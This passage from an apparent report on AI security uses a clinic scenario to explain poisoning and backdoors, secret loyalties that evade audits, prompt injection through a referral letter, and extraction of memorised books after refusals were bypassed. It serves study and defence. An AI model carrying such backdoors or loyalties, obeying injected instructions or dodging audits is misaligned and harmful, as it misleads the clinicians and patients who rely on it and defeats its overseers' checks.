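Planted text does have to survive the journey. Most of the text for pretraining, a language model's first and longest round of training, comes from the web, much of it through a public archive called Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that outsiders leave in the comment sections of other people's pages. They ran a simulation on archived pages, without posting anything on live sites, and multiplied three shares:

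0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of pages would carry planted text into the training set. This estimate multiplies the share of pages with comments by the share of planted comments that remain when software extracts the plain text, and by the share of those that then pass the filters. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters the researchers used. Another developer's filters might give a different figure. Advertisements also put outsiders' words on a page, but planting text in them failed because Common Crawl saves the page before they load.

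The filters in this pipeline remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or poorly written, but they don't check whether claims are true. They passed 7.2% of pages with genuine comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted ones.

Labelling raises a similar problem with authorisation. Developers often buy examples from outside contractors for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected material. An attacker who gets a job with the contractor has permission to write labels and can submit wrong ones through the normal process.

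### How many planted documents it takes

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack must make up a fixed percentage of the data, the volume of data protects large models well. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). An attacker would need roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each to make up 0.1% of that training data.

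Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times.

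The documents were meant to create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The largest model's training data contained more than twenty times as much clean text, but this did not prevent the attack from working. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which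 offsets the dilution.

The researchers implanted other behaviours in two further sets of experiments. In one, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their percentage. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

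They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor by fine-tuning and fitted a formula to the share of triggered prompts on which it worked:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number planted. As *β* grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 1. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of planted examples needed for an 80% success rate by only about a sixth. The formula predicts the number itself poorly, probably because its constants are rounded. It gives 32 to 37, whereas the experiments needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit similar data.

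Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests. If the clinic's vendor had tested a model like this one, its accuracy figure would have been correct for the system the clinic received, but the testing would have missed the one case the attacker cared about.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, later training weakened the backdoors. They trained the German-switching models further on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. But these examples directly countered the implanted behaviour, and a developer can write such examples only for behaviour it already expects. Graf and colleagues planted opinions favouring one company over another,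 such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned their models on more ordinary chat and safety examples. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text amounting to 0.1% of training tokens shifted preferences by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

The 13-billion-parameter gibberish models had no such later training, so the study doesn't show that a backdoor planted on the web would survive into a finished product. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting documents they control into the training set at all, not the number they need. The researchers put theirs there directly.

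Adding clean data does not always weaken the effect of bad data, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even make a backdoor work. They told a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and another copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

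The suggested explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the planted lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German, and training tends to attach German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only cue. The effect also appeared in a simple image classifier, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to 500 mislabelled ones raised a particular error on marked test images from 9.8% to 60.5%. All of these experiments used small models, and none involved pretraining. Even so, they expose a weakness in judging data quality item by item or batch by batch. An inspector could read all 5,000 number lists and find nothing wrong, because the harm depends on what else is in the training set.

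### What a matching hash proves

Suppose a developer collects a training set that contains 250 planted documents and publishes the set's hash. A year later, the clinic's vendor downloads the set, computes the hash and gets the same value. The match is excellent evidence that the data have not changed since the developer hashed them, so the planted documents are still there.

It also matters what the hash covers, because some datasets are only lists of web links. LAION-400M, a collection for training image models, lists the addresses and captions of pictures, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a site's owner lets its domain name lapse in the meantime, whoever buys the name decides what the old links return. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M (about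 40,000 pictures), or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset, by spending about $60 on expired domains. A hash of the list would still match, because the addresses would not have changed.

A separate hash for each picture would expose the switch. But the hash would also change if the website had only resized the picture or saved it in a new format. Discarding every mismatch would therefore lose some sound data, while developers who keep mismatched pictures need some other reason to believe the pictures are harmless.

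Provenance records can supply such a reason. They show where data came from, who collected them and when, and what has been done to them since. Knowing that hospital pharmacists wrote a dosing table gives the clinic some grounds to expect it to be right, which a hash cannot do. Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance in filtering, by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also propose comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. Provenance also helps after a failure, because a developer who discovers that one source was bad can find everything that came from it, provided the records cover individual documents.

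A provenance record is also data, so it may be false or altered. A digital signature from the pharmacists would expose later edits, but it would not reveal mistakes they made before signing.

### Documents read at run time and agent memory

The documents that the clinic's assistant reads while it works affect its answers immediately, without any training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist invented all of it, including the championship behind the ranking. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the chatbots probably looked the page up, since companies don't normally retrain a large model overnight. Nobody had tampered with the page, but its content was false and the chatbots still used it as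 a source.

One such page can be enough, while a training attack needs hundreds of documents, but the damage is easier to repair. Once the clinic removes a false letter from a patient's file, the assistant stops reading it, whereas a developer who finds poisoned pretraining data may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Agent memory makes the repair harder, because many agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose a patient sends in a forged letter in which a specialist approves a higher opioid dose, and the assistant saves the note "higher dose approved". Staff later spot the forgery and delete the letter, but the note remains, with no record of its source. At the next visit, the assistant treats the note as the clinic's own information. A check for unauthorised changes to the memory would not catch the note, because the assistant had permission to write it. Darapaneni and colleagues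 call this kind of spread a cross-layer cascade, and one of their examples is a poisoned document that leads to an action. They recommend an auditable chain from source data through retrieval and decision to action. In the clinic, every saved note would then identify its source document, so staff who deleted the letter could also find the note.

### The campaigns of 2026

In 2026, several groups deliberately fed false data to AI systems. One Reddit community devoted to this had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). For a time, the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, told people that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews quotes a media researcher who calls such attacks very effective, but its evidence is this one summary, which somebody appears to have corrected since. A search summary draws on pages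 that the search finds, so the episode doesn't show that anyone altered a model. Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the posts clearly satire. One post claimed that the vice president, aged 205, had infected Trump by biting him. Such posts were fit for use as satire, but not as a source of facts for a search summary.

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code, which its organisers ask website owners to feed to AI crawlers. They say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and promise "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). When the project became public in January, nobody knew how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter the material out.

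Zhang and colleagues have since measured part of this and found that the organisers do supply bad data, though not in every document. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three people checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 68% of these responses, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. One sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

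The material also gets past filters. When Zhang and colleagues ran the code through a public pipeline for preparing training data, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the software-sharing site GitHub. Another kind of tool, a tarpit, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed at first, but a trivial change of punctuation raised that to 91.9%. The filters check the form of a document. Using language models to check the content did not solve the problem, because the six models the researchers tried agreed poorly with the human checkers about which documents were defective.

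Much less of the material is known to have reached a training set. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve generated text to crawlers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the developers of the tools ran all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked did not appear in the archive. A single page from a tarpit called Nepenthes, captured in early 2025, was in FineWeb, a published training set. The true totals may be higher, since AI companies don't disclose what their own crawlers collect.

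Those 14 documents are not comparable with the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, because the 250 all taught one response to one trigger. Poison Fountain's documents contain assorted errors, and its organisers hope to make models worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies something closer to this general harm. Its experiments mixed gibberish, or English documents answered in French, into pretraining data and measured the models' performance on clean text. The effect depended on the size of the model and on how far training had progressed, so the figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many faulty pages would do general damage. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure whether Poison Fountain's material reaches training data and survives filtering. Testing whether it harms a model would require training one model with the material and one without,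 then comparing them.

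## Whether the model that runs is the model that was tested

After training, all that remains of planted documents is their effect on the weights. Before a doctor reads an answer, the developer publishes the weights, the clinic's vendor may adapt or compress them, and a hosting company loads them onto its servers. Engineers have a check for nearly every step, but no single check proves that the tested model produced the answer.

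### From signed file to served answer

A published model is a folder containing the weights, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, configuration files and often a template that arranges instructions and conversation into one input. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing such a folder. The publisher lists every file with its hash and digitally signs the whole list. If the files match their hashes and the signature is valid, the files haven't changed since someone with the publisher's secret key signed them. An intruder who replaces a file can't hide it by replacing the hash as well, because the new list would need a new signature. NVIDIA uses this format to sign every model version it hosts in its catalogue.

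A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole folder and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but open model-sharing sites rarely do this. Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers now sign models, but enforcing the check when a server downloads one is still manual.

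A check at download covers the file on disk, but the operator could still load a different one. Attestation, which Imamura (2026) describes in *Attestable Audit*, is meant to reveal such a swap. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor computes the hash of the code it loads there and signs that hash with a key bound to the chip. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, then compares the hash with the value it expects. The same method can cover a model. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service whose public policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Speed is not much of an obstacle, since encrypting traffic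 between the main processor and the graphics chip slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

The weak point is where the expected hash comes from. If the software is public, customers can compute the hash themselves. If it is secret, they have to get the hash from the vendor, and a match then shows only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running". Imamura proposes auditing the secret program inside a second protected environment, which signs the result, so that customers learn the outcome without seeing the program. A vendor could still run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises customers to say in advance which audits they require.

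Trusted execution environments are also built to resist hostile software, not someone who can open the machine. Researchers who monitored the memory traffic of fully updated Intel servers extracted the keys that sign attestations, then passed attestation for AI work running outside the protected area. So attestation helps a clinic less against a dishonest hosting company than against outside hackers.

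The last step is to link each answer to the running model. Sharif, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, writes that no system in production signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version. Even such a signature would have limited value because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

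Song proposes a mathematical proof instead. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights and hidden instructions without revealing them. After each answer, the provider's software picks random pieces of the computation and proves that each is correct to within rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is bad, *k* random samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

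By default, the system takes 105 samples from each of three pools. A provider that skipped half the work in a pool would escape detection with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would be very unlikely to succeed. But a provider that skips slightly less than half can pass every time, because the default rules tolerate it. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times the proving work. For a small model with 600 million parameters, one proof took seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip, which is too slow to accompany every note in a busy clinic, although checking the proof took only a hundredth of a second.

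### Before the signature and after it

A backdoor that is already in the weights when the developer signs them passes all of these checks. The signature is valid because the developer did sign those weights, the hash matches at download, and the attestation correctly identifies the model. Even Song's proof would show only that the provider had run the backdoored model faithfully. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) notes that the recipient cannot find the backdoor just by inspecting the weights, either. Signing still helps if somebody discovers the backdoor later, because the hash identifies every copy that contains it and the signature shows who released it.

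Many changes made to a model after signing are legitimate. If a vendor fine-tunes a signed model on clinical notes, for example, the new weights have a new hash. The developer's signature no longer applies to them, and the developer's test results cannot be assumed to apply either.

Compression has the same effect, and it is very common. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, but people who run models on their own computers often use copies that store about 4 bits per weight, usually made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm such a copy's origin by compressing the signed original again and comparing the files bit for bit. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its publisher had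 built the compression software for an outsider to repeat the work, partly because the file format has no field for this information.

The files can sometimes be reproduced, however. Liu and Tsai tried four collections whose publishers had disclosed most of the other details. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight target files on one common type of processor and five on another. The details were a compiler setting that affects how the program rounds when it multiplies and adds, and a recipe for how strongly to compress each part of the model. Fixing the compiler setting gave identical files on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could make their files checkable with almost no loss of model quality.

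Having whoever compresses the model sign the result would be simpler, but the signature wouldn't show that the copy is faithful. Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest compressor can validly sign a backdoored file. Recompressing the original would expose the backdoored file, but not a fault in the original weights. Even a faithful copy is a rounded version of the model, so the clinic needs tests of the copy before it relies on the original's score for doses.

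### Testing a hosted model from outside

Many vendors don't have the weights of the model they use. They send text to a provider's API, an interface through which programs exchange requests and answers, and pay for a named model. The provider can save money by running a cheaper one instead.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The resellers' services had appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 model endpoints (addresses that each offer one named model) at three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' supply routes were undocumented, so the failure rate can't be applied to mainstream providers. The researchers also caution that the cause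 of a poor score can't be determined from the score alone, and that even a close match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

Auditors have developed several tests that use only the returned text. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure numerical facts on which the official model gives the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. Other models repeat those answers less often, so too many mismatches suggest a substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers, because each model has its own biases in choosing them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, requires a copy of the genuine model's weights. The auditor runs each returned answer through the genuine model and computes

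z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise measures how improbable the model finds the words. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for a common shift. The auditor then counts the answers with *z* above 3, since another model's answers tend to stand out individually.

| Test | Auditor needs | False alarms | Substitution detected |
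|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Official API | 0 of 16 honest cases | 155 of 155 complete swaps; 95% when 15% of requests go to another model |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Trusted endpoint for the model | 1.7% | 85% on average when 30% of requests go to another model |
| *API-TAIL* | Model's weights | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of requests go to another model; none in one setting |

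The rows come from different models and substitutes, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Some of the figures also look better than they should because the samples are small. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still raise no alarm in 16 honest cases about one time in twenty. The 85% average covers only pairs of models that the auditors had found easy enough to tell apart. In the setting where *API-TAIL* detected nothing, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, a likely choice for a provider that wants to cut costs unnoticed.

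A test can also raise an alarm when no one is cheating. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attributed this to compression and to differences in the low-level software that does the arithmetic. Such alarms are misleading for a customer who suspects fraud but informative for the clinic, because a compressed copy is not the model the vendor tested.

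Fang and colleagues tried their test on 28 endpoints in the field, and it flagged seven. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, one or two would be expected by chance, so most of the seven probably did differ from the official model. But a provider that recognises the test questions can send just those to the genuine model. A pass also covers only the period of the test, and a provider may switch models when demand is high. The clinic's vendor can make cheating harder by taking consultations of its own, for which it already has correct notes, and mixing them into everyday traffic. It then learns how accurate the running system is, whichever model is in use.

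### Secret loyalties

In *AI Integrity*, a report posted in June, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the idea of integrity to a model's behaviour as well as its files. They define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise what a system does. Because the definition covers secret changes as well as unauthorized ones, the vendor's instruction to favour a drug company's painkiller violates integrity if the vendor hides it, even though it leaves integrity in the usual sense intact. The definition also lets them count a company's own executives as a threat, since senior leaders can often override security controls. It doesn't specify who must know about a change for it not to be secret, though, and companies routinely keep their standing instructions confidential for ordinary commercial reasons.

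The report separates sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions, through backdoors to what Banerjee and Aarne call sophisticated secret loyalties. A model with such a loyalty would scheme on the attacker's behalf in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models could not yet do this but might soon be able to. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses a broader definition that covers any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, even if it does not scheme.

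Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned open models of three sizes to encourage extreme action in favour of one politician, but only with users who showed certain views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and the models' ordinary answers hardly changed. Auditors tried five techniques, including direct questions. None worked until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what activated the behaviour. Once they had the name, the best success rate was 17%. Reading the training data worked better, but a customer such as the clinic would rarely see that data. A language model that read it could pick out the planted conversations, although less precisely as they became rarer, and the experiments did not test shares below 3% of the data.

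Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than confidentiality or availability. Outages cost companies revenue, so they have a commercial incentive to keep systems available. For confidentiality, RAND has published a framework for protecting weights that matches security levels to types of attacker. Integrity has no equivalent. This is their assessment rather than a measurement, and it applies better to a model's behaviour than to its files, which have had a signing format since 2025.

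They recommend four actions to the US government:

- exercises in which intelligence staff try to break into AI companies and private security firms try to poison their models
- voluntary NIST standards
- a centre where developers and security agencies share information about attacks
- research programmes on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and limiting the damage a compromised model can do

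The standards would let users confirm which model version and standing instructions they are getting, and would require regular checks of the weights against a signed hash. These measures work well against a swapped model. The report's call for several people to approve each release is more useful against a disloyal executive, who may control the signing, but only if the approvers are free to refuse.

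### When the attack arrives as text

Suppose a patient sends the clinic a referral letter that contains a sentence addressed to the AI assistant, and the assistant obeys it as if the doctor had written it. This is prompt injection, and it doesn't violate integrity as classically defined, because nobody has made an unauthorised change to anything. The clinic has stored the letter exactly as it arrived, the weights match their signed hash, and attestation confirms the model and its standing instructions.

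The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat the parts differently, but training does not guarantee that they will.

Some researchers respond by widening integrity. An essay among Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "integrity"* lists prompt injection alongside stickers that fool computer vision, and says that the layer through which an agent observes the world "lacks authentication and integrity". Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, extend integrity to a model's inputs and outputs as well as the model. They describe security as a game in which an adversary has stated powers, such as adding text to what the model reads. The adversary wins if the result breaks a condition φ, which can combine several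 requirements:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

Here φ₁ might require the result to be helpful and φ₂ might require it to be harmless, and ∧ means both must hold. An injection that changes a dose clearly counts as a failure. But somebody has to write φ, and Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. Their version of integrity also includes preventing incorrect answers, which merges it with accuracy. A clinic told that "integrity has failed" would not know whether to look for an attacker or a better model.

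Under a narrower extension, only the agent's principals may give it instructions. This fits the case more closely, but it requires distinguishing instructions from information. The assistant should suggest a lower dose if the letter reports that the patient's kidneys are failing, but it should not suggest doubling the dose just because the letter tells it to. A letter that falsely reports a specialist's approval contains no instruction, so the clinic has to catch it by checking who sent it.

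The other response treats injection as a failure of authority. A patient who may send letters but not prescribe can use the assistant to prescribe with the doctor's authority. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The remedy is to use software outside the model to limit what the assistant can do. Villa and colleagues compare two such systems, Progent and Conseca, which check an agent's actions against a policy. In the clinic, the prescribing program could refuse any prescription that a doctor had not approved through a separate screen. This check would work even if the model followed instructions in the patient's letter.

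That independence is valuable because attackers can keep trying. If each injected letter had a 1% chance of succeeding, regardless of the others, an attacker who sent 100 letters would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. So even if a developer measures a low rate of successful injections, an assistant that reads whatever people send it is only weakly protected.

For actions such as prescribing, the authority view is more useful because it gives the clinic a rule that ordinary software can enforce. It also keeps the meaning of "integrity" narrow, so nobody mistakes a matching hash for a guarantee about behaviour. But it doesn't cover harm that the assistant can do within its permissions. The assistant is allowed to summarise letters, and an injected sentence might lead it to leave out a symptom. No permission check would stop that summary, and the doctor would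 notice the omission only by reading the letter.

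## Confidentiality of training data, conversations and models

A sentence hidden in a referral letter could make the assistant leave out a symptom. It could also make the assistant breach confidentiality by copying the patient's notes into a reply to whoever wrote the letter.

### What may need to be secret, and from whom

For confidentiality, the clinic's threat model has to list what is secret and who must not see it. The list might look like this:

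| Material | Example | Who should not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old consultation notes that the vendor used for fine-tuning | Everyone who uses the model, including other clinics |
| Conversations | Today's recordings and draft notes | Other patients, outsiders, and most staff of the clinic, the vendor and the hosting company |
| Connected documents | Patient records and incoming letters | Staff who are not treating the patient |
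| System instructions | The vendor's standing instructions to the model | Rival vendors and, if the vendor prefers, the clinic |
| Weights, unless the developer has published them | The vendor's fine-tuned model | Rivals and thieves |

The provider can be a threat to confidentiality more often than customers assume. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts insiders and operators among the possible attackers, because they have privileged access to logs, prompts and data stores. When a clinic sends a consultation to a hosted model, the provider's computers normally need the text in readable form to produce an answer. A vendor's promise of confidentiality therefore usually means that people who are able to read the conversation will not do so.

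Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also argue that each place where information is kept needs its own protection. A training method that stops the model memorising notes does not fix a search function that lets a receptionist open any record. They advise designers to assume that users may recover the system instructions, and so never to put a password in them.

### Text that a model has memorised

A model can learn some passages of its training text well enough to reproduce them. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that passage, and a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract. Researchers usually require a match of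 at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction, because shorter matches may be coincidence.

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 published books from four commercial models, using only the interfaces open to paying customers. They gave a model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. If the reply was close enough, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers had to submit many variants of the request before either complied. To measure success, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words:

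share extracted = words in such passages / words in the book

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

| Model | Refused at first | Share extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
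| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Each row describes a single run with its own settings, so the table doesn't rank the models. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more than this method could extract. Most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the developers had finished gathering training data, and no model could continue it. All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

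Extracting a published novel raises questions of copyright rather than confidentiality. The result still matters to a clinic because the text was in the weights, and only refusals and output filters kept it from users. It doesn't show that a patient's letter could be extracted as easily, because a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while the letter may appear in the training data only once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply as sensitive text recurs in the fine-tuning data, so the text most at risk in a set of clinical letters may be the name and address at the top of each one. The number of repetitions at which the rise began varied between models, and even between training runs, so a vendor can't quote a safe number.

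Further training can make memorised text extractable again. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. In one experiment, they trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels, then gave the models summaries of books by other authors. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

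Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects the percentage. It counts every run of five or more matching words across 100 attempts at each excerpt, so the researchers searched about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contains. A run such as "two cups on the table" could match by chance. The summaries often contained phrases from the book too, which may have helped the models. Liu and colleagues try to limit these problems by removing overlaps with the summary, and a version of their paper describes two controls in which chance matches stayed well below the reported results.

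Their own breakdown by length still supports Cooper's main point. When they tested the models on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the measure covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, lay in runs of 50 words or more. This share varies widely, however, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs that long.

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found a similar effect with personal data. It tested three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, that had memorised email addresses from the published mail of the energy company Enron. Further training on harmless factual questions containing no personal data made the addresses easier to extract. The models never produced any of the decoy addresses that had not been in their training data, so they were recalling addresses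 rather than guessing. Their reasoning and refusals hardly changed, so the usual pre-release tests would not reveal the problem. The evidence covers only English email addresses from one company, but the clinic has reason to ask whether its vendor repeats its leakage tests after every update.

### Whether a person was in the training data

A model can reveal something about a patient without reproducing any of the patient's record. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on hospital data, where an attacker who learns that the data includes someone's record also learns that the person was a patient there.

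The basic clue is that a model tends to find text from its training less surprising than new text. But "take one tablet twice a day" will surprise no model, whatever its training data. The attacker therefore needs to compare the record with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. Suppose an investigator has one patient's letter and *N* similar letters written after the training ended. The investigator gives each a score based on how probable the model finds its exact wording, then computes

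p = (1 + number of comparison letters that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If there are 99 comparison letters and none scores as high as the patient's, *p* is 1/100. A letter from outside the training data would score highest at most 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the letter, or a near copy, was in the training data, provided that the comparison letters are similar to the patient's. Letters in another clinic's house style might all score low for that reason alone.

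An experiment on Wikipedia articles shows how much this comparison matters. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they knew which articles it had seen. Given the start of a passage, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for about 7.5% of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for passages it had never seen. Without testing unseen passages, a researcher would have counted ordinary predictability as memorisation.

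A high score on the test is evidence that a letter was in the training data, but a low score is not evidence that it was absent, because models don't memorise everything they train on. The test can also detect passages that no customer would ever extract. For some books, even a probability of 10⁻²⁷ was higher than expected for text that Llama 3.1 70B had not seen. Someone with the weights can calculate such a probability, but a customer who sees only the model's answers cannot, so keeping the weights secret also gives the training data some protection.

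An attacker may also use a model to infer facts about a person, such as a health condition. *Beyond Disclosure* notes that such inference is hard to separate from the model's ability to generalise. A model that has learned which drugs treat HIV can guess a diagnosis from a prescription, even if nothing about that patient was in the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that includes random steps, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

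P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, the developer would have been almost as likely to get the same trained model without the patient's record. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

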